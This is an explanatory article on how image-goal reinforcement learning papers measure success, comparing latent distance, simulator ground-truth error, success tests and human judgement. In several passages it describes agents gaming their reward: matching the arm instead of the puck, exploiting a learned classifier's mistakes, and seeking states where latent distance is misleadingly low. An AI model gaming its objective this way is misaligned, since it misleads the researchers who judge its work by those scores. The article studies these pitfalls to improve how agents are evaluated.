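# How image-goal reinforcement learning papers measure success: latent distance, ground-truth error and human judgement

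## How an image-goal agent works and what can be measured

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total future reward. Usually, one reward function describes one task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single policy for many tasks by giving it a description of the current goal along with each observation. For an image-goal agent, that description is a goal image, a picture of the desired outcome, such as a puck at a certain spot on a table.

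Pictures are convenient goals because anyone who can arrange a scene and photograph it can set a task, without listing objects or coordinates. But a picture doesn't come with a reward. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a pair g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact code for the goal and R_g is a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards it. In the standard setting, engineers write R_g themselves. An agent that has only a camera needs another source for R_g. Subtracting one picture from the other pixel by pixel works poorly because, as Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, two similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as images.

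They address this by comparing encodings. An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called its embedding or latent. Latent distance is the distance between the embeddings of the current view and the goal image. It replaces R_g, and the agent is treated as closer to its goal when this distance is smaller.

### One episode of RIG

Nair and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with imagined goals, or RIG. In one of their simulated tasks, the agent controls a seven-jointed Sawyer robot arm and has to push a small puck on a table to the position shown in the goal image.

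Before any practice the arm moves at random while the camera collects 10,000 images, and the researchers train a variational autoencoder (VAE) on them. A VAE consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder maps an image s to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over embeddings, q(z | s). The decoder takes an embedding z drawn from that distribution and tries to redraw the image. Training maximises

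E[log p(s | z)] − β · KL(q(z | s) || p(z)).

The expectation grows as the decoder reproduces the pixels more faithfully. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard Gaussian p(z), and the constant β sets the weight of that term. RIG uses the mean of the encoder's distribution as the embedding e(s). No term in this objective refers to the puck, so the embedding encodes the puck's position only to the extent that it helps the decoder reconstruct the image.

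With the encoder in place, an episode of practice runs as follows.

1. RIG draws a goal embedding z_g at random from a Gaussian fitted to the embeddings of the training images. This is the "imagined" goal.
2. The encoder turns the current camera image into an embedding, and the policy maps this embedding and z_g to a movement of the arm. RIG adds some noise so that the arm tries new movements.
3. The camera takes the next image, and RIG computes the reward r = −||e(s) − e(g)||, with z_g standing in for e(g) when the goal is an imagined one. The reward is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the two embeddings coincide.
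4. RIG stores the step and later reuses it with other goals, some drawn from the same Gaussian and some taken from images later in the same episode. It recomputes the reward for each.
5. From the stored steps a standard learning algorithm (TD3) trains a value function Q(z, a, z_g), which estimates the rewards that will follow if the arm makes movement a. Training shrinks the gap between Q(z, a, z_g) and r + γ max Q(z′, a′, z_g), where z′ is the next embedding, the maximum runs over the next movement a′, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The policy learns to choose movements with a high value.

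Every so often RIG also trains the encoder further on images from practice, which means that the yardstick itself shifts while the agent learns.

Latent distance is the only signal in this loop that distinguishes a good movement from a bad one. For an imagined goal, it is also almost the only measure anyone could compute. The decoder can produce an image from the goal embedding, but the puck in that image has no true position to measure against because the image doesn't come from a real scene.

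To test the policy, Nair and colleagues put the simulated arm and puck into a chosen goal position, capture an image, and feed its embedding to the trained policy. Unlike in training, the goal corresponds to an actual arrangement, and the simulator holds its coordinates. These coordinates are privileged state, meaning true positions, angles or poses that the evaluator can read but the agent cannot. RIG trains and acts on images alone, and the researchers use the true positions only to evaluate it.

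### The same distance as a planning cost

More recent systems drop the reward and the learned policy but keep the distance. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, train a world model on recorded runs of a robot or simulator. It consists of an encoder and a predictor, and the predictor learns to output the next embedding from recent embeddings and actions. At test time a planner encodes the current view and the goal image, rolls the predictor forward under a candidate sequence of actions, and assigns the sequence the cost

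C = ||ẑ_H − z_g||²,

where ẑ_H is the predicted embedding at the end of the sequence. Agents that choose actions this way are latent planners. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, give the name JEPA-WM to the family of world models whose predictor learns solely from prediction error in embedding space, and they released a tuned model of their own. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder and the predictor together from raw pixels.

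To find a sequence of actions with a good score, these planners usually rely on the cross-entropy method, which samples many sequences at random, keeps those with the best scores, samples again around those, and repeats. Maes and colleagues sample 300 sequences per round and keep the best 30. They run 30 rounds on Push-T, a simulated task in which a disk pushes a T-shaped block, and 10 rounds on their other tasks. The plan is the average of the sequences kept in the last round. Their agent follows it for 25 time steps, takes a new camera image, and plans again. Zhang and Li (2026) note in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* that the averaged plan the agent executes is never scored itself. The method also isn't guaranteed to find the plan with the best score, so a planner can fail through poor search even when the distance would have ranked the right plan first.

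The encoders differ in how they represent an image. DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had already trained on a very large collection of pictures, and does not change its weights. It represents an image as 196 patches of 384 numbers each, about 75,000 numbers in all, whereas LeWorldModel compresses the image to a single vector of 192. Raw latent distances from the two systems are therefore not comparable. Some planners also use proprioception, the robot's sensor readings of its own body. In Terver and colleagues' general form, the cost is a visual distance plus α times a distance between encodings of proprioception. When α is above zero, the cost directly rewards the planner for putting the robot's arm in the right place.

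Latent planners add another source of error to the distance. RIG measures the distance to the goal from a real camera image, while a planner measures it from a predicted embedding. The planner's distance can therefore be low because the predictor was wrong about where the actions would lead, even if the encoder is excellent.

### Training signal, selection and reported result

A measure can do three jobs in a paper. One is to serve as the training signal, the number that optimisation raises or lowers, as latent distance does in RIG. The planning cost in a latent planner plays the same role, although it only ranks plans when the agent acts and doesn't train anything.

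Researchers also use measures to choose among checkpoints (saved copies of a network's weights) and settings. Maes and colleagues, setting up a rival planner called PLDM for comparison, searched 256 configurations of its loss weights on Push-T and kept the one that performed best on held-out data. Terver and colleagues choose the best planning method for each environment before they study anything else. RIG's reward was also chosen by comparing results. Nair and colleagues considered a Mahalanobis distance, which weights each dimension of the embedding by the encoder's certainty about it and has a neater probabilistic interpretation, but plain Euclidean distance did better on simulated pushing, so they kept that. They measured performance in simulation by the true distance of objects from their goals, which means they used privileged state to choose the reward, although the reward itself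 is computed without it.

The remaining job is reporting results. Zhou and colleagues use latent distance to guide the agent, but they report the success rate over 50 start-goal pairs on four of their tasks and, for rope and loose particles, the Chamfer distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points are. RIG also reports true distances for its simulated tasks. For pushing a puck with a physical robot, where the true puck position was not available during training, the paper gives a learning curve in latent distance alongside hand measurements.

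Checkpoint selection often gets too little scrutiny. A paper can train an agent on latent distance and report object positions, but choose the best checkpoint using those same positions on the same test goals. The reported result is then a true physical distance, but it makes the agent look more accurate than it is.

### What a paper can report

Five kinds of measure recur for image-goal agents.

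| Measure | What it compares | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | The embedding of the final (or predicted) view with that of the goal image | An encoder, normally the agent's own |
| Object error | Where an object ended with where the goal places it | The simulator's privileged state; on a physical robot, a person with a ruler or a tracking system |
| Hand error | Where the robot's hand or gripper ended with where it is in the goal | The simulator's privileged state; on a physical robot, its joint sensors |
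| Success test | One or more physical errors with a fixed tolerance | The experimenter, who picks the quantities and the tolerance |
| Human verdict | The outcome with what a person takes the goal image to ask for | A person watching the robot or a recording |

The right-hand column explains much of why papers report different measures in simulation and on physical robots. A simulator gives every physical quantity directly. On a physical robot, the hand's position is still easy to get from the joint readings, but measuring the position of a puck or a cup takes extra equipment or hours of manual work. Latent distance needs no extra measurement in either setting, because the agent already computes it.

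A success test rests on physical measurement, but its author decides what counts as success. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) sets out the tests for several common tasks. When a simulated arm has to move a cube, for example, a trial succeeds if the cube comes within 4 cm of its goal position, wherever the hand is. A success test also measures the whole agent at once. Zhang and Li stress that a planner's success rate depends jointly on its score, its search and its replanning, so it does not show how well the latent distance picked among plans.

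All this leads to the central question. When the measure that trained the agent also grades it, what could show that the agent failed?

Suppose that in the pushing task the embedding changes a lot when the arm moves and hardly at all when the puck does. A VAE could plausibly learn such an embedding, because the arm covers many more pixels and drawing it well reduces the reconstruction error more. The policy then learns to match the arm's position in the goal image while the puck stays where it started. The reward rises towards zero, and a plot of latent distance shows steady improvement that doesn't distinguish this agent from one that pushes the puck to its goal. If the paper counts such an episode as solved because the latent distance is small, the episode is a false positive.

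Maes and colleagues describe an extreme case called representation collapse, in which a world model that trains its encoder on prediction error alone maps every image to the same embedding, because a constant is trivial to predict. Every view is then at distance zero from every goal, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect latent score. Maes and colleagues add a second term to the training loss to prevent this. Partial collapse, where the embedding keeps most of the scene but loses the one object that matters, is harder to rule out.

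Latent distance can still be useful to optimise. Zhou and colleagues report that DINO-WM succeeds in 90% of Push-T episodes with latent distance as its only guide to the goal, which would be unlikely if the distance were insensitive to the block. But they could establish this only because their success test uses the positions of the block and the pusher instead of their embeddings. As Hara and Suzuki explain, planning works only if the candidate with the smallest latent distance also has physical quantities within the tolerance, and the usual training loss does not enforce this. Whether this condition holds has to be tested for each encoder and task, using a measurement that does not depend on the encoder.

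## Final latent distance as a reported result

When Nair and colleagues ran RIG on a physical robot, they reported latent distance among their results because they had no better measurement while the robot was learning.

### Pushing a real puck

The task was the same as in simulation, where Nair and colleagues plot the true distance to the goal as training proceeds. On the physical robot they did not have the puck's true position during training, so their learning curve shows the return of test episodes instead. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards:

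return = −Σ ||e(s_t) − e(g)||,

where the sum runs over the time steps t. Nair and colleagues trained the robot on about 25,000 samples and describe the curve as steady progress at optimising the latent distance, which is exactly what it shows.

The return sums the negative latent distance over every step, so two policies can end equally close to the goal and have different returns. Suppose both start at a latent distance of 5 and end at 1 in a 50-step episode. If one stays at 5 for 10 steps before moving to 1, and the other stays at 5 for 40 steps, their returns are −90 and −210. A rising return curve can therefore mean that the robot ends closer to the goal in latent distance, or only that it arrives sooner.

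After training, Nair and colleagues measured by hand how far the puck ended from its goal position in 15 test runs. RIG left it 4.5 ± 2.5 cm away (mean and standard deviation), and the baseline, hindsight experience replay (HER), left it 14.9 ± 5.4 cm away. HER learns from failed episodes by treating a state the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Here it worked from raw images, with a reward based on pixel differences.

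The curve is evidence that the optimiser works, since RIG kept finding policies that scored better on its own reward. A flat curve would have suggested a bug or an unworkable set-up. The hand measurements are evidence about the puck's actual position. If there were 15 independent runs per method, the 10.4 cm gap is nearly seven times its standard error of about 1.5 cm, so luck in the test runs is unlikely to explain it. But the spread measures only variation between test runs, not how much the averages would change if the methods were trained again.

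The measurements also cover only the finished policies. Neither result links latent units to centimetres, so the curve does not show how the puck error changed during training before it reached 4.5 cm.

### The missing lower bound

Let d(s, g) be the physical distance, in centimetres, between the objects in state s and the same objects in the goal g. A small latent distance guarantees a small physical error only if there is some constant c above zero such that

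||e(s) − e(g)|| ≥ c · d(s, g)

for every state s that the agent can reach. Dividing by c gives the guarantee:

d(s, g) ≤ ||e(s) − e(g)|| / c.

The constant c is the encoder's lowest sensitivity to physical error, in latent units per centimetre. If c is 0.1, a final latent distance of 1 allows up to 10 cm of error. If two scenes that differ only in an object's position have the same embedding, c is zero and the final latent distance puts no limit on the error in that object's position.

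Even when c is known, a falling latent distance doesn't imply a falling error. If the latent distance drops from 5 to 1, the upper bound on the error falls from 50 cm to 10 cm, but the actual error could have stayed at 3 cm or grown from 3 cm to 10 cm.

The part of the scene that the encoder responds to least determines the value of *c*, however strongly the encoder responds to everything else. Suppose a large block is *a* cm from its target, a small block is *b* cm from its target, and the latent distance is √(*a*² + (0.1*b*)²). The encoder then responds ten times more strongly to the large block. A latent distance of 1 could mean that the large block is 1 cm off and the small one is in place, or that the large block is in place and the small one is 10 cm off.

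This condition is easily confused with its reverse, ||e(s) − e(g)|| ≤ L · d(s, g), which means that small physical changes cause only small latent changes. If the reverse condition holds, a large latent distance can rule out success, but a small one can't confirm it. With real cameras even the reverse condition can fail, because a change in lighting can move the embedding while every object stays still.

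Planners can work under a weaker condition than the lower bound. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) states that minimising the latent distance at the end of a plan makes sense only if a lower distance means a higher chance of reaching the goal. It illustrates how this condition can fail with a two-room navigation task, where an agent guided by raw latent distance stops near the wall instead of going through the doorway.

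There is evidence that latent distance can rank plans well. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the simulator's true dynamics and examined the 300 candidate plans in each round of planning. When at least one candidate reached the goal, latent distance ranked a successful one first 95.6% of the time on a cube task and 99.6% of the time on two-room navigation. This supports using latent distance to choose among plans, although *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found only a weak correlation between latent and physical distance. But a ranking only compares plans with each other, so even a correct one doesn't explain what a final latent distance of 1 in a results table means.

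Researchers could estimate c by collecting states with known object positions and taking the smallest ratio of latent to physical distance. Any error would be an overestimate, because states outside the sample may have lower ratios. Anyone who has true positions for the final states can report those directly, so the estimate is most useful for a robot that has a tracking system for a calibration session but not for the whole of training.

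Another approach builds the lower bound into the encoder. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (Florensa, Degrave and colleagues, 2019) trains an embedding in which the distance between two images should equal the minimum number of time steps needed to get from one to the other. If no object can move more than v cm per step, a goal d cm away takes at least d/v steps, so c = 1/v. At 2 cm per step, a latent distance of 3 would then limit the error to 6 cm. This guarantee holds only where training has produced the intended distances. Florensa and colleagues plot their learning curves using distance in position coordinates instead of latent distance.

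### What optimisation does to the evidence

The lower bound has to hold over every state the agent can reach, and that set grows as the agent learns. Since c is the smallest ratio over the set, adding states can lower it but never raise it. Nair and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. As RIG's policy improves, it may reach states unlike any in the encoder's training images. The encoder may give those states arbitrary embeddings, some of which could lie close to the goal's by accident. RIG continues to train the encoder, which should make this rarer.

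An agent that optimises latent distance is rewarded for finding states where that distance is misleadingly low and for staying in them, whereas an agent that moves at random would seldom reach such states and would soon leave. Suppose one candidate plan in 1,000 has a misleadingly low distance. Among 1,000 random plans, that one hardly affects the average. A planner that scores 300 plans in each of 30 rounds scores 9,000 in total. About nine of these would be misleading even if the planner drew them all at random, and it also searches more closely around the plans that score best. A check of the encoder on random states will therefore tend to overstate its reliability on a trained agent's final states.

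For latent planners, it also matters whether a reported distance comes from a predicted embedding or from a real final image. *D-JEPA* (2026) compares predicted latent costs with the costs that the same model computes from the views that actually followed. It notes that neither of its two statistics for this comparison is a correlation with success. Close agreement shows that the predictor forecast the embedding well, but the embedding may still lack the object's position.

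Looking again at the real scene catches many failures. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) examined 150 episodes of LeWorldModel on a simulated cube task, 52 of which failed. In 35 of the failures, the model's cost estimate after replanning from the real view was more than five times its estimate before acting. The other 17, about a third of the failures, produced no such jump, so a researcher who watched only the model's own costs for this warning sign would have missed them.

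### Why values from different encoders don't compare

Latent distance has no natural unit. Multiplying every embedding by ten multiplies every distance by ten without changing which plan looks best. Latent distance also depends on the number of dimensions, regardless of how far apart the objects are. If two embeddings differ by 0.1 in every coordinate, the Euclidean distance between them is about 1.4 with LeWorldModel's 192 dimensions and about 27 with DINO-WM's roughly 75,000.

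Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization*, report final latent error for ten controllers on seven tasks. They note that independently trained world models need not share a scale, so they keep the tasks separate. The results for one controller, generative predictive control (GPC), show why comparing errors across tasks would be misleading. On Reacher, where an arm has to match a pose, GPC has a final latent error of 110.8 and succeeds 91% of the time. On a task with a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons, its error is only 4.2, but it succeeds 37% of the time.

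Dividing by the starting distance removes the overall scale. Du, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Prediction*, plot

||z_t − z_g|| / ||z_0 − z_g||,

where z_0, z_t and z_g are the embeddings of the first view, the current view and the goal. The ratio starts at 1 whatever the encoder, but encoders can still weigh the objects differently. Return to the two blocks, and let each start 10 cm from its target. If the agent moves only the large block into place, the ratio falls to 0.10 under the encoder that responds weakly to the small block. Under an encoder that weighs both blocks equally, the same final scene gives 0.71.

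Du and colleagues use the ratio to compare their method, HIJP, which outputs actions directly instead of searching for them, with two alternatives. The first runs a cross-entropy search with HIJP's encoder, so both methods' distances are measured in the same latent space. The second, LeWorldModel, has its own encoder, so its curve isn't comparable in the same way. Even with a shared encoder, a lower distance doesn't necessarily mean more success. HIJP ends at a lower ratio than the search on all four tasks. It succeeds more often on Push-T (42% to 24%), but on Reacher both succeed in 94% of episodes.

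Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues report a more serious failure in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019). They trained simulated grippers to arrange a rope of seven pearls, using a different distance as the reward for each policy, and then scored each policy's trajectories with all the distances. One distance came from an inverse model, a network that learns to infer the robot's actions from pairs of images. It fell to about zero when the gripper reached its position in the goal image, even though the gripper had not touched the rope. The inverse model would have looked successful if they had reported only each method's own final latent distance, but they also measured the average distance between corresponding pearls, which showed that it had failed. Cosine distance also puts too much weight on the robot's own position, according to *Discovering and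 Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021).

Comparisons within a single training run can also go wrong if the encoder keeps learning. If further training shrank all of RIG's embeddings by 20%, the return would improve by 20% with no change in the robot's behaviour. Unless Nair and colleagues scored all their test episodes with the same version of the encoder, their real-robot curve mixes changes in the policy with changes in how distance is measured. Researchers can easily avoid this problem by saving the images from every test episode and encoding them all with one frozen encoder after training.

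### Latent distance as a success test

A paper could turn latent distance into a success rate by counting an episode as solved when ||e(s) − e(g)|| < ε, but this rate would have all the problems above. The rule guarantees a physical error below ε/c, so with ε = 0.5 and c = 0.1 the error can be almost 5 cm, and with c = 0 it can be any size. Rescaling the encoder or training it further changes the success rate. An agent that optimises the distance will also seek out states that the rule wrongly counts as solved. Finally, readers can't judge whether a tolerance of 0.5 latent units is strict enough for the task, as they could with a tolerance of 4 cm.

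*Wish you were here* (2021), a paper on dexterous manipulation, gives the agent a training reward of 1 when the latent distance is below a threshold. This makes positive rewards more frequent in a task where exploration is hard. A reward that is wrong in some episodes can still teach the agent something useful, but a success rate based on the same threshold would count those errors as successes. Du and colleagues state that their evaluation uses the simulator's own success test and no latent threshold.

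### The case for reporting it

Researchers can track latent distance throughout training without instruments or extra labour. A learning curve with 20 points and 15 hand-measured runs per point would require 300 measurements for each method. A team with one robot may only be able to report a learning curve if it uses latent distance.

Researchers can also use latent distance to choose a checkpoint and keep the physical measurements for evaluation. In a reaching experiment on a real robot, Yu and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest training reward under the learned distance, then measured the true distance to the goal over three runs. Three runs is a small sample, but they didn't use true distance to select the checkpoint, so the selection didn't bias the measured distance downward.

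Kim and Sreenath give another reason to report a continuous error, which is that it can separate a near miss from a hopeless failure, while a success test counts both as failures. They tested every controller on Push-T with the same start and goal pairs and the same encoder, and their results show how far the two measures agree.

| Controller | Success | Final latent error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded actions (GCBC) | 66% | 26.3 |
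| Cross-entropy search | 82% | 70.0 |
| GPC | 99% | 29.5 |
| Their own method (WATO) | 100% | 9.3 |

WATO has the best success rate and the lowest latent error, but the other methods rank differently on the two measures. GPC solves far more episodes than GCBC with a slightly higher latent error, and the cross-entropy search has by far the highest error despite succeeding more often than GCBC. Timing may explain part of this difference, because an episode counts as solved if the agent meets the criterion at any step, while the latent error comes from the last image. A controller that reaches the goal and then drifts away is counted as successful but has a large final error. WATO stops as soon as it succeeds, so it can't drift afterward. Kim and Sreenath use success as their primary measure and latent error as a complement.

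Raw pixels have the same practical advantages as latent distance and need no encoder. On a simulated rope task, *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) reported a median distance between the rope's pearls and their targets of 0.54 for agents trained on pixel distance and 0.59 for agents trained on an autoencoder's latent distance, so learning an encoder brought no improvement. A classifier that inferred the goal from a few example images did much better, at 0.27. According to the paper, the pixel result is unlikely to carry over to real images. Even in simulation, Florensa and colleagues found that pixel distance stayed at the same noisy level during a successful run until the agent was close to the goal. It never reached zero afterwards because the images never matched exactly.

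The main argument for reporting latent distance is that anything else is hard to measure, but a simulator provides true positions directly. In *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals*, Kanu, Dessalene and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot's low-level controller on the same latent reward as RIG. They report object error in centimetres and success within 2.5 cm, but not latent distance.

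## Object-position error from privileged state

In simulation, the evaluator measures object error with the test procedure that Nair and colleagues use for RIG. The evaluator moves the puck to a target position p_g, captures the goal image, and returns the scene to its starting state. After the agent acts, the evaluator reads the puck's final position p_T from the simulator and records the object error, ||p_T − p_g||.

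The mean object error is the object-position error averaged over many goals. The encoder can affect it only through the agent's actions, so an agent that matches the goal embedding but leaves the puck behind still gets a large error.

### Grading with true positions, training without them

Grading with true object positions is a legitimate way to test whether an agent can reach goals from images, as long as neither the positions nor the grades affect the agent's training or actions.

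Whether information is privileged depends on whether a physical robot could sense it. *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (Tian, Nair and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to estimate how many steps separate two images. Some of the training pairs are chosen so that the arm has nearly the same joint angles in both images, which makes the network rely on the objects. A physical robot can measure its own joint angles, so choosing pairs this way uses no privileged information, whereas choosing them by the objects' true positions would.

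Privileged state can also affect results when researchers use it to choose a checkpoint. Suppose a team saves 20 equally good checkpoints, each with a true mean error of 5 cm, and measures each on its own small sample of goals with a standard error of 0.5 cm. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 4.1 cm on average, so a paper that reports it will understate the error by about 0.9 cm. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh goals removes this bias, but researchers still couldn't have made the same choice on a robot without access to true positions.

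Privileged state can also leak into the training data. RIG's published algorithm collects the encoder's first images with an exploration policy, but two years later the same six researchers wrote in *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) that RIG pre-trained its encoder on images sampled uniformly from each environment's state space. Collecting such images requires being able to put the puck anywhere, and they show the encoder arrangements that a randomly moving arm might seldom produce. For their own comparison, the researchers dropped the pre-training and trained the encoder alongside the policy.

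### The simulated results of RIG and Skew-Fit

Nair and colleagues plot the final distance of the objects, including the arm, from their goals against the number of simulation steps. Each curve shows the mean over five seeds (independent training runs) with a 95% confidence interval. RIG ended closer to its goals than the earlier image-based methods on reaching and pushing, even though those methods had the advantage of training on real goal images from the test distribution, while RIG generated its own.

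Nair and colleagues also trained an "oracle" that used true positions for both its observations and its reward. RIG came close to the oracle on most tasks and beat it at pushing two pucks. They think the oracle's reward has local minima, where every small movement makes the reward worse even though the goal is still far off. True distance can therefore be a poor training signal and still be a sound measure of success.

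Skew-Fit keeps RIG's latent reward but gives more weight to rarely visited states when the agent picks its practice goals. To test whether this widens the range of goals the agent can reach, Pong and colleagues sample goal images uniformly from the simulator's valid states and measure the final distance to the true state shown in each image. They report the mean and standard deviation over six seeds. Skew-Fit did better than RIG and the other methods on all three simulated tasks. On pushing, it halved the final distance compared with the same method without the extra weight on rare states.

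They say this kind of evaluation "is only practical in simulation", since someone has to place objects throughout the workspace and then measure where they end up. For a physical door, they judged success by eye.

The curves in the two papers aren't interchangeable, even for pushing. RIG's measure includes the arm, while Skew-Fit's counts only the puck.

### What a mean error hides

Take two agents that each attempt ten goals, all 10 cm from where the puck starts.

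| Agent | Final errors | Mean error | Episodes within 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 cm in all ten episodes | 5 cm | 0 |
| B | 0 cm in five episodes, 10 cm in the other five | 5 cm | 5 |

Two agents can have the same mean object-position error but need different fixes. Agent A pushes the puck halfway to the goal every time, so it lacks precision. Agent B solves half of the goals and never touches the puck in the rest, so it has learned only some of the goals.

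The spread over episodes distinguishes the two agents, since it is 0 cm for A and 5 cm for B. Error bars across seeds can't show this difference, because if every training run of agent B solves half of its goals, every run has a mean of 5 cm and the error bars have zero width. RIG reports the spread over test runs when it measures the physical puck's position by hand, but its simulated curves show only the variation between seeds.

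Pong and colleagues compared the states that RIG and Skew-Fit reached for the same goals. Both methods handled goals near the starting position, but only Skew-Fit reached the harder ones. RIG's mean error on uniformly sampled goals therefore combines its results on near goals that it reaches and far goals that it misses. They also counted how often each agent picked up the object during practice. For the earlier methods, the rate hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps, which is more direct evidence than any average distance that those agents were neglecting the object.

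A mean error also needs to be compared with the error of an agent that never moves the object. Skew-Fit's puck goals lie in a 30 by 20 cm box. If the goals are uniform, such an agent has a mean error of about 9.7 cm when the puck starts in the middle and 19.4 cm when it starts in a corner. A result of 8 cm would be poor in the first case and fairly good in the second. On the door task, where goal angles run from 0 to 0.83 radians, a door that stays shut is off by 0.42 radians on average. On the pickup task, a quarter of the test goals have the object on the ground, so an agent that never lifts it could still get those right.

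Narrowing the range of goals lowers an idle agent's error, and probably a trained agent's too. The pushing goals in one of RIG's supplementary experiments cover only three quarters of the usual width, so its errors shouldn't be compared directly with those of the main experiment.

In their object-pushing tests, Tian and colleagues take goals from recorded runs in which the object moved at least a minimum distance, so an agent that does nothing can't succeed just because the goal was close to the object's starting position. Papers that report distances can account for this by giving the starting error beside the final error. If the error drops from 10 cm to 4 cm, the agent closed 60% of the gap. Goals that start almost solved need separate treatment, because dividing by a tiny starting error makes the percentage meaningless.

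### Ropes, rotations and things the agent can't control

For many goals, the position of an object's centre is the wrong thing to measure. A rope, for example, can be centred in the right place but bent into the wrong shape.

*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* grades its simulated rope of pearls by shape. The evaluator shifts the final rope and the goal rope so that their centres of mass coincide, then averages the distance between matching pearls. The shift removes differences in the rope's position on the table, which doesn't matter in these tasks. The agents scored as follows over 30 test tasks:

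| What the agent was trained on | Median distance | 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier learned from example images | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Autoencoder latent distance | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| The true pearl distance itself (oracle) | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

The percentiles show some of the variation between tasks that a mean leaves out. Three quarters of the tasks with the learned classifier ended at 0.34 or below, but only a quarter of those with pixel distance did, so pixel distance worked tolerably on some shapes and badly on most. Even the oracle, an agent trained directly on this measure, ended at 0.16 rather than zero.

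In most tasks where the classifier-trained agent did badly, the learning algorithm had still raised the agent's reward, which suggests that the agent was exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

Measuring the average distance between matching pearls can give a large error even when the image matches the goal. If a straight line of seven identical pearls, spaced 1 cm apart, is turned end for end, the picture is unchanged but the average distance is 3.4 cm. The Chamfer distance that Zhou and colleagues use for rope pairs each point with its nearest neighbour in the other set, so it would be zero here. It is better when the rope's two ends are interchangeable, but worse when a particular end has to reach a particular place.

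Orientation raises a similar question, because degrees and centimetres can't simply be added. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, gets round this by describing a cube by its corners, which combine position and rotation in a single distance. Take the four corners of a square face, each R cm from its centre. If the centre is t cm off and the face has turned by an angle θ, the mean squared distance of the corners from their targets is

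t² + 4R² sin²(θ/2).

With R = 3.5 cm, a cube in exactly the right place but turned by 45° has a corner error of about 2.7 cm, although the distance between centres is zero. The same rotation produces a larger corner error for a large box than for a small one.

A goal image may also show things that the agent can't influence. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) tested DISCERN, an agent that learns its own measure of similarity to the goal image, on the video game Seaquest. Goal images from the game show both the submarine that the player steers and the fish around it. The researchers wrote a detector for the submarine and ignored the fish when measuring success. They counted a goal as reached if the submarine ended within 10% of the playable area of its goal position, both horizontally and vertically.

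They applied the same 10% rule to simulated machines, using the simulator's true state. They removed variables outside the agent's control, such as the position of a target marker, and required every remaining variable to end within 10% of its range. Each agent attempted 100 goals with 20 trials per goal.

Warde-Farley and colleagues also scored each variable separately. On a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, DISCERN learned to match the position of the cart but not the angle of the pole. The combined score would have recorded this as failure. On a harder task with a robot arm, no method reached more than a negligible share of the goals, but the separate scores showed that DISCERN had learned to control more of the variables than the other methods had.

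This approach depends on an accurate list of what the agent can control. The pole's angle stayed on the list even though gravity makes most of the goal poses unstable. If evaluators removed every variable the agent failed to match, every failure would count as a success, so they should base the list on the mechanics of the task and settle it before anyone sees the results.

### Details the goal image doesn't show

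Privileged error can penalize an agent for details that the goal image doesn't show. Suppose the arm hides a small block in the goal image, and the block is equally likely to be in either of two places 10 cm apart. No agent working from that image can average less than 5 cm of error on the block. Symmetry causes the same problem, because a cube with identical faces looks the same after a quarter turn, but with R = 3.5 cm its corner error is about 5 cm. Low resolution also limits what the agent can match. Skew-Fit's images are 48 pixels on a side, so if the camera's view spanned 60 cm of table, each pixel would cover 1.25 cm.

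The objection is right about absolute values, since part of a 6 cm error may be unavoidable. It matters less when agents attempt the same goals, because they all face the same unavoidable error. It also doesn't justify going back to latent distance. If the block is hidden in both the goal image and the final view, its position can't affect either embedding, so the agent gets a perfect score wherever the block is. Occlusion can distort pixel distance too. Tian and colleagues moved an object around a simulated table while keeping the goal image fixed, and found that pixel distance had a false low point away from the goal, which they attributed to occlusion.

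The penalty is fair if the hidden block matters to the person who set the goal. In that case the task is unfinished, and the problem is the goal image. Otherwise, the evaluator should leave the block out of the measure, as Warde-Farley and colleagues did with the fish.

Evaluators can also make the detail visible. Skew-Fit's pickup task draws a larger sphere over the small cube so that the agent can see it more easily, and the sphere doesn't collide with anything. Where that isn't possible, evaluators could train a separate network to predict the object's position from goal images and report its error on new images. If the network is typically off by 2 cm, differences of a few millimetres between agents deserve little weight.

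### How current benchmarks grade

Current benchmarks tend to use the simulator's true state to mark each episode as a pass or a fail, then report the share of passes. *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, gives each task five preset state-goal pairs and averages the success rate over them. An episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so the agent does not have to stay there, and the final error of a successful episode adds little information beyond the pass itself.

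OGBench also has a variant that helps with the mismatch between the goal image and the success measure by replacing the goal with only the information that the success test checks, such as the x and y coordinates in a maze. If an agent does much better with the coordinates than with the image, its difficulty is largely in working out from the image what it has to achieve.

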